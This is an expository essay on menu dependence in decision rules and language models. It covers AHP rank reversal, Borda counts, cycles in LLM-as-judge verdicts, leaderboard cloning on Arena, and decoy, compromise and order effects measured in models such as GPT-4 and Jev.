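If she only meant that speed matters a bit more "in general", neither recommendation follows from what she said. Dyer's remedy was to combine AHP with multiattribute utility theory, in which weights and scores refer to the same fixed ranges. If both scales run from 0 to 10, for example, A beats B by 0.62 to 0.55, whatever other machines are available. If the speed scale runs to 20 to leave room for faster machines, and the weights stay the same, B wins by 0.41 to 0.40. The assistant therefore has to tell the customer what the ranges are before it asks for her weights.

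Saaty's best-known defence is about a woman buying a hat. She slightly prefers hat A to hat B, but when the clerk finds a second copy of A, she buys B, because she doesn't want to meet someone wearing the same hat. Saaty weights style at 0.4 and rareness at 0.6. On his figures, B scores about twice as much as either copy of A once the second appears.

Her choice is reasonable, for the same kind of reason as the dinner guest's. But Saaty gets the reversal by changing an input. The two hats are equally rare before the copy appears, and afterwards he rates B six times as good as A on rareness. If we keep the rareness ratings equal, A still beats B, by 0.37 to 0.26. The woman's dislike of duplicates explains the reversal, and any method that recorded it would give the same answer.

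His example about staff has a different flaw. A company values Jack above Susan because only Jack has computer skills. It then hires John, who has them too, so it needs Jack's skills less and may reasonably prefer Susan. But the ranking changes because John was hired. If he were only a third candidate for a single post, the company would still have nobody to run its computers, and John's application would be no reason to prefer Susan.

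Saaty, Vargas and Whitaker's later paper, *Addressing with Brevity Criticisms of the Analytic Hierarchy Process* (2009), recommends the distributive version when it matters that the chosen option is unique, and an "ideal" version, which divides by the best score, when it doesn't. *Some Comments on Saaty's AHP* takes a similar middle position, that reversal doesn't invalidate the method but makes it necessary to say where it is suitable. A person can value uniqueness, but the distributive version expresses this poorly because it penalises A for sharing *any* strength with C, including quality, which most buyers don't mind sharing.

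Saaty and colleagues also describe a way to preserve the order of existing options by keeping the scale set by the first menu. In the laptop example, A then stays ahead of B when the very fast laptop arrives. But if the fast laptop had been on the first menu, B would have been ahead of A from the start, so the ranking depends on which products the shop stocked first.

Some of AHP's other inputs are just as arbitrary. *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (Mazurek and Calvo, 2025) examines a NASA exercise in which astronauts compared features of a planned lunar station. The astronauts said only which of two features was more important, and NASA's manual coded "more important" as 2. Among the first six features, trash removal ranks above the room table if the code is 2 and below it if the code is 6, even though the features and the astronauts' answers are the same.

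### Counting places

Rankings alone can produce the same problem. Suppose five language models judge three answers. Three judges rank them A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A. If only A and B are on the menu, A wins by three votes to two. Adding C makes B the winner under the Borda count, even though every judge ranks C below B. The Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second, so B gets 7 points, A gets 6 and C gets 2.

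C matters because two judges put it between B and A. B now leads A by two points instead of one on each of their ballots, while A still leads B by one point on each of the other three.

One can defend this as a measure of how strongly the judges feel, since a judge who ranks B first and A last may see a bigger difference between them than a judge who ranks them next to each other. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, mention proposals by Donald Saari and Eric Maskin to relax Arrow's condition by letting the comparison of two options depend on how many others each judge ranks between them.

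The defence works only if the options in between are a fair sample of those that could have been there. If someone submits a second answer almost identical to C, and each judge ranks it just below C, B's lead grows from one point to three, even though the two judges don't like B any better than before. A developer could avoid this by computing the totals once over a fixed list of answers, but that list would need the same scrutiny as any other reference set.

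### Cyclic verdicts by model judges

Majority voting on pairs would pick A from both menus here, since three of the five judges put A first. This method fails when the votes form a cycle, which a single language model can produce on its own. Developers often have one model grade others by showing it two answers to the same instruction and asking which is better.

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) looked for cycles in such verdicts, using trios of chatbots with different gaps in strength. In one trio, win rates on a public leaderboard were 51%, 27% and 15%, and in another the two weaker chatbots were within a point of each other. According to *ELSPR* (2025), even GPT-4, an advanced judge for its time, produced cycles often enough to undermine its verdicts, and six prompt templates helped only a little. *Who can we trust?* (2026) describes two attempted repairs. TrustJudge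 aggregates the comparisons probabilistically, and LLM-RankFusion combines the rankings of several models.

A rate of cycles is hard to interpret without a baseline. A judge that tossed a fair coin for each of three pairs would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. So cycles among answers of similar quality may be noise. A cycle that persists when the judge repeats each comparison many times needs another explanation. For example, the judge may focus on accuracy in one pair and style in the next. A developer might endorse either criterion, but probably not an unrequested switch between them.

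Comparing every answer with one fixed baseline hides cycles in the judge's preferences but doesn't remove them. Suppose the judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. With A as the baseline, C wins and B loses, so C ranks above B, although the judge prefers B to C. Using B or C as the baseline reverses one of the other pairs in the same way.

### Leaderboards and their entrants

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, ranks language models by human votes. A user sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better answer. The site then fits a Bradley–Terry model, which applies the constant-ratio rule to pairs. It gives each language model a single score and sets the log-odds that one beats another equal to the difference between their scores.

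If votes follow that formula exactly, a new entrant can change the order of two existing models only by chance, but otherwise the order can depend on which other models have entered. When every pair gets the same number of votes, Bradley–Terry ranks models by their total wins, much like a Borda count. Suppose A beats B in 55 of 100 votes, A beats C in 60 of 100, and B beats C in 80 of 100. A ranks first when only A and B are compared. Adding C brings A's total to 115 wins and B's to 125, so B ranks first because it beats C more often than A does.

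Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analysed 1.8 million Arena votes and found that the stronger of two related models wins more often than the formula predicts from their scores. For instance, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, while their results against the same other models implied 60.3%. For versions of the same model, the log-odds of the stronger one winning were 1.37 times as large as predicted.

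This had little effect on the overall ranking. When Bakshi and colleagues corrected for relatedness, no model moved more than three places and no two related models swapped places, mainly because about 89% of the votes were between unrelated models. The error matters more to a developer measuring how much a new version improves on the old one, but direct votes between the two versions avoid it.

Developers can also gain from adding similar models because chance affects the rankings. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) in which identical copies of a model were submitted to Arena and one ranked several places above the other. Each copy gets its own random sample of votes, and the developer can advertise whichever does best. If ten developers each enter one equally good model, each has a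 10% chance of coming first. If one of them enters five copies instead, its chance rises to 5 in 14, or 36%.

Hays and colleagues simulated this using Arena's published scores from January 1, 2026 as the true qualities. Some models gained seven or more places from a single clone. The gains were larger in categories with few votes per pair and for models whose scores were close to those of many others. With unlimited votes, both the gains and the clone's effect on the order of the other models would disappear.

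They propose making each developer rank its own models in advance, then capping each model's score at the lowest score of any model the developer ranked above it. A second copy of a model then can't score higher than the first, so the developer has to choose which copy to rely on before the votes come in. This has a drawback when a developer cares about separate categories. A good open-weight model could lose its category because a closed model ranked above it had an unlucky run of votes.

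Bakshi and colleagues also tested larger menus by having four language models choose among two or three answers to each of 200 prompts. When a third answer was added to those from models A and B, the odds of the judges choosing B over A were about 10% higher if the third answer came from a close relative of A than if it came from an unrelated model. The relative took votes mostly from A, which is the similarity effect.

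Much of this may come from pooling different prompts. Suppose half the prompts are about mathematics, where model S is four times as strong as T, and half are about poetry, where T is four times as strong as S. Overall, S and T each win half the votes. Now add an exact twin of S. The odds between S and T stay the same on each kind of prompt, but over all prompts S gets 31% of the votes and T gets 39%. When Bakshi and colleagues compared choices on the same prompt in their experiment, the average effect fell to about 3%, which could be due to chance. Two of the four judges still showed a clear effect.

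A user who consults a leaderboard normally wants to know which model gives better answers. When the user compares two models, the other entrants help measure this, and their number depends on what developers chose to submit. If adding another entrant reverses the order of the two models, the leaderboard's operator can't justify the reversal by anything the user values in the mix of entrants.

### A planner who uses the menu

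Peitler and Schlag argue that a planner who combines several people's preferences should sometimes use the menu, because it provides useful context. They discuss two rules. Menu-contingent utilitarianism scores each person's worst option on the menu 0 and their best 1, then adds up the scores. Setting-contingent utilitarianism does the same with everything that could conceivably be on the menu. They prove that each rule is the only one that meets a particular set of requirements, which include coherent preferences over lotteries, respect for unanimous preferences and equal treatment of people. Under the menu-contingent rule, adding an option doesn't change how the existing options rank if nobody considers it better than their best existing option or worse than their worst.

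An example with five children is meant to show that context matters. Under option x, four children get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies. Under y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. Four of the five prefer x, but anyone who knows what is at stake would choose y. The planner can recognise the stakes by considering four more options. In each, a different one of the first four children dies and the others get 1,001 toys, which shows that losing one toy is trivial compared with dying.

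The example is a better argument for the setting-contingent rule than for the menu-contingent one. If only x and y are on the menu, every child's scale runs from one to the other, so x scores 4 and y scores 1. The menu-contingent planner therefore chooses x and lets the fifth child die. Adding the four terrible options raises y's score to almost 5, and the planner saves the child. The setting-contingent planner considers those options whether or not they are available, so it chooses y both times.

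Peitler and Schlag recommend the setting-contingent rule for public policy, where successive decisions ought to be consistent. They recommend the menu-contingent rule for bargaining, where a fair share depends on what the parties can achieve. The menu in bargaining includes only deals that no party finds worse than no deal, so each party's scale starts at the no-deal outcome.

Suppose two business partners would get 3 each without a deal. Deal A gives them 8 and 4, and deal B gives them 5 and 6. Each deal's score is the sum of the partners' gains, with each gain divided by the most that partner could gain from any deal both would accept. A scores 1 + 0.33 and B scores 0.4 + 1, so B wins. Adding a deal that gives them 0 and 5 would change nothing, because the first partner would refuse it. But if a deal that gives them 3 and 9 becomes possible, the second partner could gain 6 instead of 3,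 so her extra 2 points under B count for half as much. A then wins with 1.17, against 1 for the new deal and 0.9 for B.

Here the relative scale does express a value, that each partner's gain should count in proportion to what she could have gained. One can still object to the result, in which the second partner gets 4 instead of 6 because a deal that suited her better became possible.

Peitler and Schlag also recommend the menu-contingent rule "for practical convenience" when the planner knows nothing about preferences outside the menu. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) gives practical reasons for the 0-to-1 scale as well: it stops people from dominating the total by reporting enormous utilities, and it is partly a "trick of the trade" that makes certain mathematical guarantees possible. But as *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) points out, Kenneth Arrow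 noticed in 1951 that adding or removing a dominated option could change the result.

The fairness argument doesn't extend to the shopping assistant, even though the assistant uses almost the same formula. Each business partner can claim a fair share of what a deal makes possible, but speed and battery life matter only as much as the customer cares about them. Adding a slower laptop to the options gives her no reason to care less about the difference in speed between A and B.

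## How added options shift the choices of language models

Adding a laptop to the options can also change a language model's advice, even though the model doesn't use a fixed speed scale that a slow laptop could stretch. Psychologists and marketing researchers documented such effects in people decades ago, and most experiments on language models reuse those researchers' designs.

### Decoys, compromises and lookalikes

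Suppose a customer is choosing between two laptops. Laptop A has a speed score of 8 and 6 hours of battery life, and laptop B has a speed score of 6 and 8 hours of battery life. The shop then adds a third laptop.

| The added laptop | Speed | Battery life | Expected result | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse than B in both respects, but better than A on battery life | 5 | 7 hours | B gains | Attraction effect |
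| More extreme than B | 4 | 10 hours | B gains, because it is now in the middle | Compromise effect |
| Similar to B and about as good | 5.5 | 8.5 hours | B loses more than A does | Similarity effect |
| B under another brand name | 6 | 8 hours | Theories disagree | Clone |

In the first row, B is the target, A is the competitor and the added laptop is the decoy. The attraction and similarity effects both involve adding something close to B, but the attraction effect raises B's share of choices and the similarity effect lowers it. This is because hardly anyone buys a decoy that is plainly inferior to B, while a laptop about as good as B competes for the same customers.

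The attraction effect has two variations. A phantom decoy is better than the target but unavailable, like a sold-out laptop still on display. In a repulsion effect, the decoy makes its target less popular.

An attraction effect may raise B's odds against A or B's share of all choices. A rise in share is stronger evidence of menu dependence. Suppose an adviser draws one of several fixed rankings at random and recommends the available option that ranks highest. Adding a third laptop can't raise the share of A or B, because a ranking that puts A above B will still do so after the addition, and the reverse is also true. *Associative Networks in Decision Making* (2026) calls this condition regularity and says that all random utility models, the standard models of variable choice, satisfy it. If a decoy raises B's share from 50% to 60%, no mixture of fixed rankings can explain the rise. A similarity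 effect is easier to explain, since mixing rankings that favour speed with rankings that favour battery life will produce one.

### Two predictions about a clone

Suppose an adviser picks A 40% of the time and B 60%, and the shop adds an exact copy of B. The constant-ratio rule gives the copy the same strength as B, so A's share falls to 25%. The economist Gerard Debreu objected to this prediction in 1960. Transport researchers know his objection as the red bus/blue bus problem. If half of commuters drive and half take a red bus, painting some of the buses blue shouldn't reduce the share of drivers to a third.

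The psychologist Amos Tversky proposed a different theory, elimination by aspects, in 1972. The chooser picks a feature at random, with more important features more likely to be picked, and discards every option that lacks it. She repeats this until one option is left. Suppose she picks speed first 40% of the time and battery life first 60% of the time. When she picks speed first, she takes A, whether or not B has a copy. When she picks battery life first, B and its copy both survive, and she chooses between them arbitrarily.

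| Menu | A | B | Copy of B | Odds of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 40% | 60% | – | 2 to 3 |
| With copy, constant-ratio rule | 25% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 2 to 3 |
| With copy, elimination by aspects | 40% | 30% | 30% | 4 to 3 |

Elimination by aspects changes the odds between A and B when a copy of B is added, but it gives the more sensible shares, because anyone who wanted speed still wants it. But if the adviser announces only its most probable option, it recommends B from the pair and A once the copy is listed, because the two copies divide B's share. The adviser could avoid this by adding up the shares of identical options before choosing. Constant odds are therefore the wrong standard when an option is duplicated, but the customer can still expect the advice to stay the same.

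### How well the effects hold up in people

Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported the attraction effect in consumer choices in 1982, and Itamar Simonson described the compromise effect in 1989. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (Valkanova and Yordanov, 2024) cites later studies that found attraction effects in hiring and policy choices, and in frogs and amoeboid organisms.

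Replications have been less consistent. In 2014 Shane Frederick and colleagues, and separately Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn, reported many failures to replicate the effect. It was clearest when experimenters described products by numbers, such as a price and a quality rating, and it often disappeared when people saw pictures or tried the products. Huber and colleagues replied that the effect is reliable in experiments that keep the main features of the original design. A language model that chooses from a list of prices and ratings does so under the conditions in which people are most susceptible to the effect.

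Evidence from real shops is recent and mixed. Devine, Goulding and colleagues (2025) report in *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making* that decoys sway actual purchases as well as choices in the laboratory. They note that whether a decoy effect is visible depends on the product category, the kind of attributes and how the options are arranged. But across more than 140,000 searches on a flight aggregator, recommending an extra itinerary that was worse than the cheapest or the fastest one generally did not change what users booked.

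### Decoys from GPT-3 to GPT-4

Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Instructed to Bias*, tested whether decoys affect language models and whether further training after pretraining makes the effect worse. A pretrained model has only learned to predict text. Developers then usually tune it on examples of instructions and good answers, and often on human ratings of its answers. The researchers had pretrained and tuned models choose among frying pans, phones, cars and properties described by price and quality. They listed the products in every order and measured how much more often a model chose the target when a decoy was present.

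| Model | Tuned on instructions? | Change when the target is the expensive product | Change when the target is the cheap product |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 DaVinci | No | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| DaVinci-003 | Yes, and on human feedback | −0.02 | +0.08 |
| T5 | No | +0.02 | −0.15 |
| Flan-T5 | Yes | −0.18 | +0.20 |
| Mistral 7B | No | +0.03 | −0.05 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Yes | +0.24 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4, after one formatting example | Yes, and on human feedback | +0.38 | +0.05 |

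GPT-4 shows a large attraction effect when the target is the expensive product. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that tuning introduces or amplifies human-like biases, but their decoy results support this less clearly than their results on two other biases.

Zero isn't a neutral score. A model that ignored the products and always chose the last one listed would pick the target half the time from two products and a third of the time from three, for a score of −0.17. DaVinci's scores are close to that, and Itzhak and colleagues found that it almost always chose the last product. Its scores therefore reflect a failure to compare the products, not resistance to the decoy. Some of the increase after tuning may show only that the tuned models had started to take the products into account.

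Flan-T5 scored −0.18 for a different reason. The model chose the expensive product almost every time even without a decoy, so adding one could hardly raise the target's share. When the decoy was even more expensive, the model sometimes chose it instead. This is worse for the customer than an attraction effect, because the model recommended the decoy itself.

Valkanova and Yordanov tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as recruiters for six jobs, each with two equally important qualifications. For a nursing post, the target candidate had 3 years' experience of clinical decision-making and 6 of patient care, and the competitor had 6 and 3. The decoy had 2 and 5, so it had less experience than the target in both areas but more than the competitor in patient care. The researchers averaged the results over all the orders in which the candidates could appear.

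Adding the decoy made GPT-3.5 more likely to choose the target for all six jobs, and GPT-4 for five of the six. No mixture of fixed rankings can explain these increases in the target's own share. The exception was GPT-4's choice of a mechanical engineer, where one qualification was an academic degree. When Valkanova and Yordanov gave the decoy the same degree as the target, the effect appeared there too.

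They then tried a decoy at every possible combination of qualifications. A decoy worse than the competitor helped the competitor, as expected, while one worse than both other candidates made little difference. GPT-4, and less clearly GPT-3.5, also showed the compromise effect, in which adding an extreme candidate helps whoever ends up in the middle. Phantom decoys, who were better than the target but had no work permit, had a weaker and less consistent effect.

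GPT-3.5 favoured the target more when the decoy's pronoun matched the target's, even though pronouns have nothing to do with qualifications. GPT-4 showed no significant difference of this kind. Warning the models about decoys didn't remove the attraction effect.

Decoys can enter a real hiring process by accident. If a database keeps a candidate's old CV along with the current one, the old CV is a decoy for the new one. Valkanova and Yordanov point out that candidates could also exploit the effect by submitting a second, inferior application under a false name.

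Decoys also affect judgments of credibility. Larger and more recent models were better at telling credible search results from misinformation, but they tended to rate a piece of misinformation more highly when a more blatant one appeared alongside it. Models showed this effect under more conditions and on more topics than people did.

Customers usually ask a model for suggestions, so Xie, Huang and Busemeyer (2025), in *A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models*, asked several GPT models for suggestions and lists of pros and cons as well as choice probabilities. The probabilities showed similarity, attraction, repulsion and compromise effects, though where each effect occurred differed somewhat from the human pattern. The suggestions and the pros and cons also depended on the other options, so an assistant that explains its advice can be as menu-dependent as one that only names an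 option.

### The test of Jev

In October 2026, Rajput and colleagues ran the largest test of added options, making 299,463 calls to Jev. They registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance. Jev had to sort banking queries and other requests by what the user wanted, and news stories by topic. For each text, the researchers paired the right label with the wrong label that Jev was most likely to choose, measured the odds between the two, and then added a third label. They focused on the 647 texts for which both labels had a real chance of being chosen.

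The shifts are in nats, a unit based on natural logarithms. A shift of x nats multiplies or divides the odds by e to the power x, so 0.69 nats doubles or halves them. In the main tests, Jev's typical shift was between 0.20 and 0.52 nats, a factor of 1.2 to 1.7. Even a label from an unrelated subject, which received at most 0.1% of the probability, shifted the odds by 0.20 to 0.23 nats. A shift of 0.20 nats changes odds of 2 to 1 to about 2.4 to 1 or 1.6 to 1.

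On average, the shifts suggest a similarity effect. When the third label resembled the wrong answer, it reduced that answer's probability and moved the odds towards the right answer by an average of 0.10 nats. An attraction effect would have moved them the other way. A label that resembled the right answer had no detectable average effect. These averages are much smaller than the typical shifts, so the odds must have moved in different directions for different texts. A developer who knows that a label resembles the wrong answer therefore still can't predict much about how adding it will affect a particular query.

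This result doesn't rule out attraction effects like those in the hiring study. A decoy has to be worse than the target in some respects and no better in any. Labels such as "lost card" and "stolen card" can't be ranked that way, because each one either fits the customer's message or doesn't. Rajput and colleagues leave tests with dominated and extreme options for future work.

For the clone test, they added a paraphrase of the wrong label. Jev's average probabilities fell between the two theories.

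| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the paraphrase | 65.6% | 34.4% | – |
| After, constant-ratio rule | 48.8% | 25.6% | 25.6% |
| After, elimination by aspects | 65.6% | 17.2% | 17.2% |
| After, Jev | 64.0% | 23.6% | 12.4% |

The right answer lost almost none of its share, as elimination by aspects predicts. But the paraphrase got only about a third of its combined share with the original wrong answer, where a true equivalent would have got half. The log odds of the right answer over the original wrong answer rose by 0.37 nats, about half of the 0.69 that elimination by aspects predicts. This partial splitting probably accounts for some of the changes in Jev's top answer, which were most common when the added label was a paraphrase. If the wrong answer was ahead, splitting its share could put the right answer first.

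Longer lists distorted the odds more. When the added labels were unrelated, the typical shift rose from 0.26 nats at 4 options to 0.68 at 32 and 1.02 at 255. A shift of 1 nat can lower a probability of 70% to 46% or raise it to 86%. On average, adding many unrelated labels also pushed the odds against the right answer, and accuracy fell from 85.3% with two options to 81.4% with 255. With labels from the same subject, the shifts were smaller and accuracy fell only to 83.9%. Adding other questions to the same call had no measurable effect, so the interference occurs only among options for the same question.

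Rajput and colleagues ran some of the same tests on two other models. Kev-4B scores each label without seeing the others, and its odds shifted by only 0.01 to 0.03 nats, compared with 0.70 to 1.10 nats for a version of Qwen3.5 that read all the labels in its prompt. But Kev-4B's more stable odds didn't make it more accurate on long lists. On the contested texts, its accuracy fell from 74.7% with two options to 57.8% with 255, while Jev's fell from 72.9% to 62.7%. Reading the labels together may help Jev, even though it makes the model's probabilities depend on the list.

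### A repeat on an open model

Jev's developer does not publish how Jev works, so Rajput and colleagues could only infer this from its answers. In *Rigel-Ladon*, Khan, Tiwari and Kumar R (2026) repeated the test in November 2026 on Laya, an open model with the same kind of interface. They shuffled the wrong labels once for each trial and added them one at a time, so each list contained all the shorter ones.

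The odds between the right answer and a fixed rival again depended on the length of the list. In the version of Laya that Khan and colleagues had tuned themselves, each doubling of the list raised the raw score of the right answer, relative to the rival's, by 0.80 to 2.07 nats. This version divides its raw scores by 5 before turning them into probabilities, so the reported odds rose by a factor of about 1.2 to 1.5. In the released version, the raw shift was 0.24 to 0.54 nats per doubling. All of these shifts favoured the right answer, whereas long unrelated padding favoured the wrong one in Jev, so the direction evidently depends on the model or on what is added.

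The developers built a second source of menu dependence into the released version. It divides the raw scores by 1.91 when there are two options, by 1.00 when there are six to ten, and by 0.5 when there are more than ten. If the right answer led its rival by 1.91 points in every list, the reported odds would be 2.7 to 1 with two options, 6.8 to 1 with six, and 46 to 1 with twelve. Dividing all the scores in a list by the same number can't change which option comes first, but changing the divisor with the length of the list means that probabilities from short and long lists can't be compared. Khan and colleagues removed this effect before they measured the shifts above.

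They also asked Laya to compare the right answer with each rival separately. They predicted the model's accuracy on the full list to within 4.7 percentage points by counting a text as correct when the right answer won every comparison. They also combined the pairwise odds to predict the probability of the right answer, but these predictions were much worse, with average errors of 9 to 23 points.

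Despite the agreement on accuracy, some of Laya's choices reversed. In 22 to 38% of the cases where Laya chose a wrong label from the full list, it chose the right label over each of the others in pairwise comparisons. Like the laptop assistant, it violated contraction consistency, because it picked a label from the full list that it rejected when the right answer was the only alternative. Laya is also sensitive to the order of the options, so some of these reversals may come from order rather than from the extra labels.

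### An asset that nobody should want

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* provides the clearest evidence about more familiar models. In its experiment, twelve models chose between two financial assets, then chose again after the addition of a third with a lower expected return and higher risk than either. The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. The paper reports the results on an index that equals 1 if the odds of choosing one of the original assets over the other stay the same, and 0.5 if those odds triple or fall to a third.

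The average index ranged from 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.12 for Gemma 4, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 0.50 and GPT-4o at 0.30. An average index of 0.12 implies very large changes in the odds. But the index measures only the size of a change, not its direction, so it can't be used to identify an attraction or repulsion effect. Both of the original assets were better than the third, so the usual theory of attraction doesn't predict that either should gain on the other. In the hiring study, adding a candidate worse than both others made little difference.

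In every comparison where one asset was better in both respects, all twelve models gave it the higher probability. Adding an asset usually didn't change how the models ranked the two original assets, but it did change how strongly they preferred one to the other. Someone who saw only the recommendations would therefore notice a difference mainly when the original two were nearly tied.

Some of the measured instability in the commercial models may be noise. For several of them, the experiment had to estimate probabilities from repeated answers. Random variation in those estimates always lowers the index, because the index counts changes in either direction. This doesn't affect the seven open-weight models, whose exact scores are available. Those seven include the models with the highest and lowest index.

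### Where the effects could come from

Models may have learned to respond to decoys from human text, which reflects people's own sensitivity to decoys and includes marketing textbooks that explain how to use them. Itzhak and colleagues suggest that the data used for tuning may contain similar questions and answers. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) found that models' choices of a safe option depended on whether it was in a currency that people subjectively prefer. This mattered about as much as the amount of money. Models therefore seem to copy some human preferences even when only the numbers should matter, but this experiment didn't add any options.

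Imitation can't easily explain all the results. A model has no reason to learn from human text that an unrelated news topic should change the odds between two banking queries. The effect of adding an asset that is worse than both of the others also doesn't match the usual human pattern. Attraction effects occur in frogs and amoeboid organisms too, which suggests that they can arise from some simple way of comparing options, without being learned from anyone.

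An added option can shift a model's choice if the model judges each option relative to the others. *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (2024) had models choose repeatedly among options and showed them the payoff of each. Their choices fitted a simple learning rule that records payoffs relative to the alternatives available at the time. When the prompt compared the payoffs explicitly, the models chose better from familiar sets of options but worse when the options appeared in new sets. The paper also found preliminary evidence of the same relative scoring inside a pretrained model, which counts against the idea that fine-tuning creates all of these biases.

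The Borda count can produce an attraction effect without any psychology if rankings by speed and battery life replace voters' rankings. With only two laptops, A and B have one point each. Adding the decoy from the first table gives both a point for speed but only B a point for battery life, so B leads 3 to 2. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) analyses a rule of this kind and proves that it cannot produce the compromise effect. The middle laptop is second on both attributes, while each of its rivals is first on one and last on the other, so all three have the same total. GPT-4 showed both effects in the hiring study, so it can't have been using this rule alone.

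*Associative Networks in Decision Making* treats a decoy as evidence in favour of the option that beats it. This reasoning doesn't justify an attraction effect in the hiring study, because the prompt already listed everything relevant about the two serious candidates.

Added options compete with existing ones for a limited amount of probability, but this competition alone does not explain changes in the odds between two existing options. Under the constant-ratio rule, an added option takes probability from both and leaves their odds unchanged. Kev-4B's options compete in this way, and their odds hardly move.

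The scores themselves must change, and in most language models they can, because the attention mechanism lets each part of the text draw on other parts when the model computes its scores. In Laya, a further layer lets the representations of the options influence one another directly. Rajput and colleagues' comparison supports this explanation, since the model that scored labels separately had almost no shift and the one that read them all in its prompt had the largest. The explanation covers how an added option can affect the odds, but not why it helps one option and hurts another, which presumably depends on what each model learned in training.

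*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* proposes a link between these shifts in odds and position bias, the tendency to favour an option because of where it appears on the list. Across all twelve models, the correlation between the two indices is only about 0.24. Gemma 4 had both the strongest position bias and the largest shifts, but Gemma 2 had large shifts with little position bias, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had small shifts despite extreme position bias. Both problems may arise because the models read the list as one text.

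### Whether larger models or more reasoning help

Larger models have not been reliably better at ignoring an added option. Among five pairs of smaller and larger models in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, the larger model did worse in four and about equally well in the fifth.

| Developer | Smaller model | Index | Larger model | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 8B | 0.64 | Qwen 3 14B | 0.32 |
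| Meta | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.92 | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 |
| Google | Gemma 2 9B | 0.33 | Gemma 4 31B | 0.12 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o mini | 0.59 | GPT-4o | 0.30 |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.50 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.50 |

This comparison exaggerates the problem, at least for the open-weight models. The larger models in the first three rows respond more sharply to differences between assets. If an added asset changed every perceived difference by 10%, it would shift the odds more in a model that had been nearly certain than in one that had been nearly indifferent. Among the seven open-weight models, sharper models almost always have a lower index, and the sharpest has the lowest. A larger shift in the odds therefore needn't mean more changed recommendations.

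The decoy studies found a similar pattern. In the hiring study, the average attraction effect was larger for GPT-4 than for GPT-3.5, and more kinds of candidate could act as decoys for GPT-4. Itzhak and colleagues compared two sizes of Flan-T5 and found that the larger one was more susceptible to decoys when the target was the cheap product but less susceptible when it was the expensive one. The lower susceptibility may be an artefact of the larger model's near-total preference for expensive products.

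It is harder to say whether reasoning helps, because most experiments on reasoning change the wording or presentation of a choice but not the options. For example, *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) found that models chose a premium product more often when the prompt described the purchase as a treat rather than an ordinary purchase. This sensitivity may be justified, since a customer who wants a treat may want something different. It isn't menu dependence, because no option was added or removed.

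In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a realistic online shop to test AI shopping agents. According to the MIT Media Lab, more than 80,000 experiments on 17 agents showed that order, ratings, prices and nudges influenced the agents' choices far more than people's. A nudge changes how a choice is presented, for example by preselecting a default, to steer the chooser without removing options. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* also found larger effects in models than in people. It reports that reasoning models were sometimes closer to the human level, but inconsistently, and that they used a lot of computation.

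*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that models which reason before answering were consistently more rational on standard tests of choice than models which don't, but those tests don't include decoys. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) gives models increasing amounts of reasoning and tests them for six biases, including anchoring and loss aversion, but it doesn't test decoys either.

*A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 3,600 agents bought groceries from a simulated shop. The agents ran on six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with either no reasoning or a high level of it. With more reasoning, preselected products influenced the agents less, mainly in the providers' flagship models, but messages about what other shoppers had chosen influenced them more,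 mainly in the smaller models. The effect of reasoning therefore varied with the type of nudge, which is a reason not to assume that its benefits carry over to decoys.

Reasoning might lead a model to ignore a decoy as irrelevant. It might instead lead the model to favor B because B beats the decoy, C, on everything, as people sometimes do when they have to justify a choice. Halimeh and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kevin Bösch which found that decoys affect agents that operate websites, but there appear to be no tests of whether reasoning strengthens or weakens this effect in the newest models. A developer could find out by running the hiring experiment on a current model with reasoning switched on and off.

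## How the order of the list shifts the choice

Changing the order of the same options can also change which one an assistant recommends. Suppose a customer pastes the descriptions of laptops A and B into a chat, and the assistant recommends A. She then pastes the same descriptions with B first, and it recommends B. This is called an order effect, and it is usually caused by position bias.

The justifications for menu dependence don't apply here, because changing the order leaves the menu as {A, B}. The best available payoff in each state doesn't change, so neither does each laptop's regret. Coming second doesn't make a laptop more harmful relative to a default or to the other laptop. A norm such as the employer's ban on the most expensive model rules out the same laptop in either order. Under rules like these, order can affect the choice only by breaking ties.

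An order effect is in one way a more basic failure than a violation of contraction consistency. An adviser with an order effect picks A or B from the same menu depending on how the options are listed. Unless it regards A and B as tied, it has no choice function, so its picks from different menus cannot be tested for contraction consistency.

### When the order is evidence

The order of a list sometimes carries information. Suppose the assistant can't tell from the specifications whether laptop A or laptop B is better, but knows that the shop sorts its laptops by customer satisfaction and that this puts the better of any two first 70% of the time. The assistant should then recommend whichever comes first. The customer in the unfamiliar restaurant reasoned the same way when he took frog's legs as a sign of a good kitchen. The order no longer justifies the choice if the assistant learns that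 it is arbitrary, or if the assistant already knows everything the shop used to sort the list.

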